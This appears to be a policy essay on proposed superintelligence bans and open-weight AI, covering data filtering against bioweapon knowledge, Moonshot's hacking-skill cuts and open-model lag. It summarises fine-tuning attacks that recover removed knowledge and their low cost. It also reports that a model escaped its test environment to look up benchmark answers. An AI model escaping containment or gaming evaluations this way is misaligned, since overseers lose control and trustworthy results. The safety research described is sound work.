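Any ban needs inspectors, and campaigners often compare it to arms control. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, thought governments already knew how to make such agreements, but noted that private companies build AI, whereas states own nuclear weapons. The speaker added that more powerful AI systems are generally more dangerous too, so inspectors could not simply allow useful systems and forbid harmful ones.

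Critics also fear the powers that enforcement would give the state. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, compares a ban on superintelligence to the existing ban on chemical weapons and argues that banning one more technology would not lead to totalitarianism. This argument, like ControlAI's plans for inspection, is plausible only while dangerous models need enormous data centres to train.

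The objection politicians raise most often is China. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders answered that Americans could negotiate with China, as Ronald Reagan had with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, and that Britain should ban superintelligence at home before building a coalition.

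Trump and the commentary disagree mainly about whether the winner would control what it had built. Suppose a government thinks it has a probability p of controlling its own superintelligence, that success would be worth V, and that failure would cost it L. If every other country holds back, building one is worthwhile only if:

p × V > (1 − p) × L

If failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the government should build only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of keeping control. A leader who is optimistic but less sure than that should still prefer a ban that everyone obeys.

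If the government expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway, its own restraint no longer prevents the loss, and even a poor chance of control may look better than leaving the attempt to someone else. This is why some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry gets to set its own safety rules according to how much risk it will tolerate. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't address what China would do. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements abroad, though its domestic pause would start before anyone had signed one.

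A British ban would be less risky, because few people expect Britain to win the race to superintelligence on its own. It would still affect Google DeepMind, a leading developer with headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to another country.

### After the November 2026 elections

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and it had little chance of passing. In November Democrats won both houses, and will take control in January 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that a congresswoman called for a ban on superintelligence after the results (*Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI laws had become much more likely, but that AI had not decided many races.

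The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, including many Republicans.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar was already proposing a narrower measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. He thought some Republicans might support it. Days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Casar's proposal resembles the first condition in *A Narrow Path*, that AIs should not improve AIs, and it might win more votes than a ban on superintelligence.

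It would also be harder to write than its nickname suggests. Reason noted that the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to help build the next model, so Congress would have to decide how much of that help to allow. A strict limit would disrupt the companies' daily work, while a loose one might allow the process Casar wants to stop, as long as a person approved each step.

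## 2025 to 2026: EleutherAI on dangerous capabilities in open models

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, agrees with more of the case against frontier AI than one might expect from her policy work. In August 2026, she said on *The Information Bottleneck*, a podcast by AI researchers Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush, that if the goal was to make the world as safe as possible, people should not be developing frontier models, "just full stop". A year earlier, EleutherAI had published its main technical answer to the argument that open weights become more dangerous as models improve.

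### What Biderman said about frontier models

Biderman's remark is conditional, and she has goals besides safety. *Lessons from Stella Biderman*, Antoine Buteau's collection of quotations from her interviews, quotes her as saying that democracy is important and that exporting technology is a critical part of "modern day imperialism". Buteau prints each remark without the question or reasoning around it, so any connection between them is partly a guess. But the remarks fit what Biderman told the US Senate in 2023, when she objected to wide use of AI that only its developers and their chosen auditors could examine.

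She may have meant that frontier development is a mistake, but that the public needs its own models while that development continues. In that case, she might welcome a ban that applied to every company. Or she may accept some danger in return for spreading power more widely. She might then oppose even an effective ban if it left the strongest permitted AI with a few firms or officials. She has no known position on the campaign for a ban.

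She also said that the path to a safer world is "to make AIs less agentic", meaning less able to pursue a goal through many steps on their own. This is close to what Conjecture wanted from cognitive emulation, and ControlAI also favours more limited systems. Open weights make such limits hard to maintain. Anyone who downloads a model that only answers questions can connect it to software that runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step.

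Biderman said she had long expected faster progress than most people did, and that recent progress had surprised even her. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to publish models until they become dangerous, because they would have to notice the danger in time to stop.

### Models that never learn the dangerous facts

Developers usually train a model on almost everything they can find, then teach it to refuse certain questions. The knowledge remains, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to filter such knowledge out of the training data. They came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and AISI, the British government institute where Sid Black works. Biderman had the original idea. CoreWeave, EleutherAI's supplier in 2021, donated processors for developing the filters.

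Their full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of documents contain few or none of these words and are kept without further checks. A small language model then judges whether the rest concern a dangerous subject. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training a model.

The team trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as one of the Pythia models. The team trained one model on unfiltered text. For the strictest version, it skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list had flagged, about one in twelve.

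O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that never presented the choices side by side, and on it the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

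The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had missed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The main rival method was circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. The two methods failed in different places:

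| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Held | Soon failed |
| Long fine-tuning on weapons-related biology | Largely held | Much weaker |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning, then putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The Wikipedia result matters for honest users because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could accidentally remove circuit breaking. That fine-tuning would not restore facts the model had never learned.

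Filtering failed when the answer was in the prompt because filtered models could still use information they were given. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the model was also fine-tuned.

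O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that someone who can find a dangerous paper can read it without a model's help, but MIRI had warned in 2024 that AI might explain such material in terms a particular user could follow. The models in the experiment were too weak to show how much a strong one would help. A company with a closed model could also filter more selectively, by giving vetted scientists a library of sensitive papers and keeping it from everyone else, but nobody can enforce that arrangement on a downloaded model.

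### What the safeguard would cost to break

Running ten thousand steps takes little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. An attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

Good data is harder to get. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues thought that collecting text for a real attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. If they are right, the safeguard would stop an amateur but only delay a government. It would also become much weaker if anyone published a suitable collection, because every attacker could reuse it. EleutherAI had argued for openness since 2021 and released the models and code, but to make open models safer it withheld its data set of filtered pretraining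 text "in an abundance of caution".

Filtering training data may not work for other dangers. Researchers who filtered out toxic language found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering works better for weapons-related biology because it consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can be rude, or willing to help a criminal, without knowing anything precise. A model probably doesn't need precise knowledge to deceive an overseer or resist shutdown either. Filtering is therefore a promising defence against some kinds of misuse but much less promising against loss of control.

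The team also tried training models on deliberately false biology. This added little protection and often improved the filtered models' scores. The team did not test a model near the frontier. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remained. O'Brien and colleagues called for tests on larger models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove dangerous hacking skills from a far stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a version trained with cyberattack material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the version trained without it solved 81 per cent.

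Moonshot's test was demanding. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The cuts lowered its success rate from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling its failure rate. The previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

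This does not prove that filtering fails on large models. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 and removed the material only from later stages of training, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking remained in the new model. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered from the beginning. Moonshot might have achieved more by doing the same, but it would have had to train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters again.

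Hacking is probably also harder to separate from useful skills. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability came with broad training on code. Finding a flaw requires much the same understanding whether the aim is to exploit it or to fix it. Removing papers on altering viruses from the training data can leave a good general model, but removing everything useful for hacking might leave a model that is bad at programming.

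Moonshot said it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Leahy had described almost the same limit for EleutherAI in 2022. Both limits have the same weakness, because they loosen whenever a company releases a stronger closed model.

Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. An attacker who wanted the best free hacking model therefore had little reason to choose K3.1 Pro, and withholding it would have achieved little. DeepSeek could make the same argument for releasing its next model. A series of releases may add a great deal of danger even if each one adds almost none to what is already available.

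### How far behind open models are

EleutherAI's case in 2021 rested partly on the claim that others would soon copy whatever a leading company built, but the first open model as good as GPT-3 took 23 months to appear. By mid-2026, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach the same level, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on the Artificial Analysis index of model ability. The gap had been nearly ten months in December 2024. The lag is longer for hacking, according to both *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, which reports AISI's estimate.

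| Source | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, mid-2026 | General | 3.4 months for the best open model |
| AISI, reported by The Decoder in 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

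*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, in which case the general figures make open models look better than they are.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Four months corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's scale, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If frontier models improve faster, a four-month lag will leave open models with a larger gap in ability.

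### The 2021 premises in 2026

The shorter lag supports EleutherAI's claim that secrecy does not last. It also weakens the argument that models of GPT-3's size were safe to publish because GPT-3 had existed for about a year without disaster. An open model may now be released only three months after its closed equivalent, which leaves much less experience to learn from. Constantin reported that in August 2026 K3 escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, which its developer presumably did not intend.

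Outsiders do get a little time to test some models before the weights are published. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), jointly assessed K3's hacking ability. Moonshot had released K3 through its own services on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That gap of at most eleven days is much shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full.

EleutherAI's members had argued that the most dangerous actors were rich enough to train their own models, and this claim has held up worst. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later open model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which many criminals can afford even though almost none could train GLM-5.3 themselves.

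The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. It puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. Exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 deaths a year, so the larger figure requires a chance about three times as high or some deadlier outbreaks. Both figures are guesses, but either is far too large to ignore.

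The author nonetheless thought such models would probably do more good than harm, because they would help outside researchers reduce the risk of an AI takeover and make the public more aware of it. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh many deaths. He added that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

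This is EleutherAI's research argument with far higher stakes. One reader doubted the evidence for it, having found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The reader thought they mostly used models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. The author replied that people also used a model with 70 billion and would probably move to larger ones. *Deep Ignorance* needed only a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but it also required control over the training data, which even a frontier model's weights would not have provided.

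EleutherAI's remaining premise was that hiding models does not protect public debate from propaganda. The dispute over open weights has since largely shifted from propaganda to hacking and biology.

### Attackers and defenders

On the podcast, Biderman said she saw no reason to believe that wide access to AI would help hackers more than defenders "in the long run", and that giving defenders these tools had on average made the world more secure. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

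Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, called that overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both could be right, Biderman about the long run and Papadatos about the meantime. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace vulnerable software after a closed model first shows that AI can attack it. If open models catch up in six months, anyone can attack the hospital for the other six, and if they catch up in three, for the other nine.

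The defence argument also depends on defenders being able to fix weaknesses quickly. Programmers can fix a flaw in Firefox and send the update to everyone, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Biderman limited her remark to cybersecurity, and her institute's research on filtering suggests she does not expect defenders to have the same advantage in biology.

### Whether a ban would have to cover open weights

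The British bill to ban superintelligence would forbid people to develop, deploy or operate it. On its face, this says nothing about publishing weaker models, and if nobody may build a superintelligence there will be none to publish. The difficulty is that people can improve a model after downloading it. Let c be the ability of a published model, u the most that anyone could add to it later, and S the level that the law forbids. Publishing the model is compatible with the ban only if:

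c + u < S

How strict the limits on open weights must be therefore depends on u. Scott Alexander thinks it is small. In a note to his post on Astral Codex Ten, he said he had opposed OpenAI's early plan to be open because he expected anyone with a leaked algorithm to become a frontier developer. He now thinks people can use an open model but cannot improve on it. Leahy thinks u could be enormous, since he believes a lucky group of hackers might already be able to build AGI from Llama 3.

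Moonshot's results suggest an answer somewhere between them. Moonshot raised K3's hacking score from 33.3 to 90.5 per cent in about three months, mostly through further training. K3's weights were due to become public in July, so another large company or a government could have tried the same with its own copy, though a hobbyist could not have afforded it. The results cover only one skill and don't show how close K3 was to superintelligence, but they do show that a published model can be far from its final ability.

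Filtering can reduce u if the missing ability depends on particular facts. Nobody has shown that filtering works for AI research, the ability campaigners most want to control. Like hacking, AI research draws on general programming skill.

Some people who fear loss of control do want limits on open models. The blogger thezvi, who described the federal bills, headed a section of his July newsletter "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he wanted AI to help discover drugs, but asked whether a model should be open-source if it might also help someone make a weapon of unprecedented power. *A Narrow Path* would restrict publication indirectly, by requiring developers to keep AI systems in an assigned environment.

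A few AI safety groups have proposed rules that would in practice ban open weights, but Alexander said they see this as collateral damage, not a goal. He thought they should openly admit the damage. Doing so is fair to people who run open models, because they need to know whether a law would forbid what they do, even if its sponsors don't object to it.

The essay on biological weapons separates the questions further. Its author advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against open weights while the main danger was amateurs making weapons, because a campaign would start a damaging fight over models they might find useful. He expected to change his mind about releases once AI could speed up algorithmic progress by about half, or could copy itself and survive without human help. METR's November 2026 estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving measured something different,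 but if closed models are near the threshold for algorithmic progress, open models could reach it within months.

He guessed that companies and governments would probably stop publishing by then without any campaign. Moonshot is a reason to doubt this, because it saw a dangerous ability growing, removed some of it and published the model anyway. The American government's voluntary reviews of hacking risk might not apply to such a release, since they reportedly cover only certain closed models.

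*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposed tiers of openness based on how well a developer had shown that a model was safe to publish. This would replace the current situation, in which one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Under such a system, EleutherAI's small research models would easily qualify for open release, but K3.1 Pro would be a hard case because its developer tested the danger carefully and found that most of it remained.

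Sanders and Casar's bill would leave less room for judgement. K3.1 Pro might well have the hacking ability the bill forbids as a "precursor", and because the bill covers possession, anyone who had already downloaded the weights might have to delete them. Casar's narrower proposal against recursive self-improvement could leave possession legal, but inspectors would then have to worry about what people were doing with every copy capable of helping with AI research.
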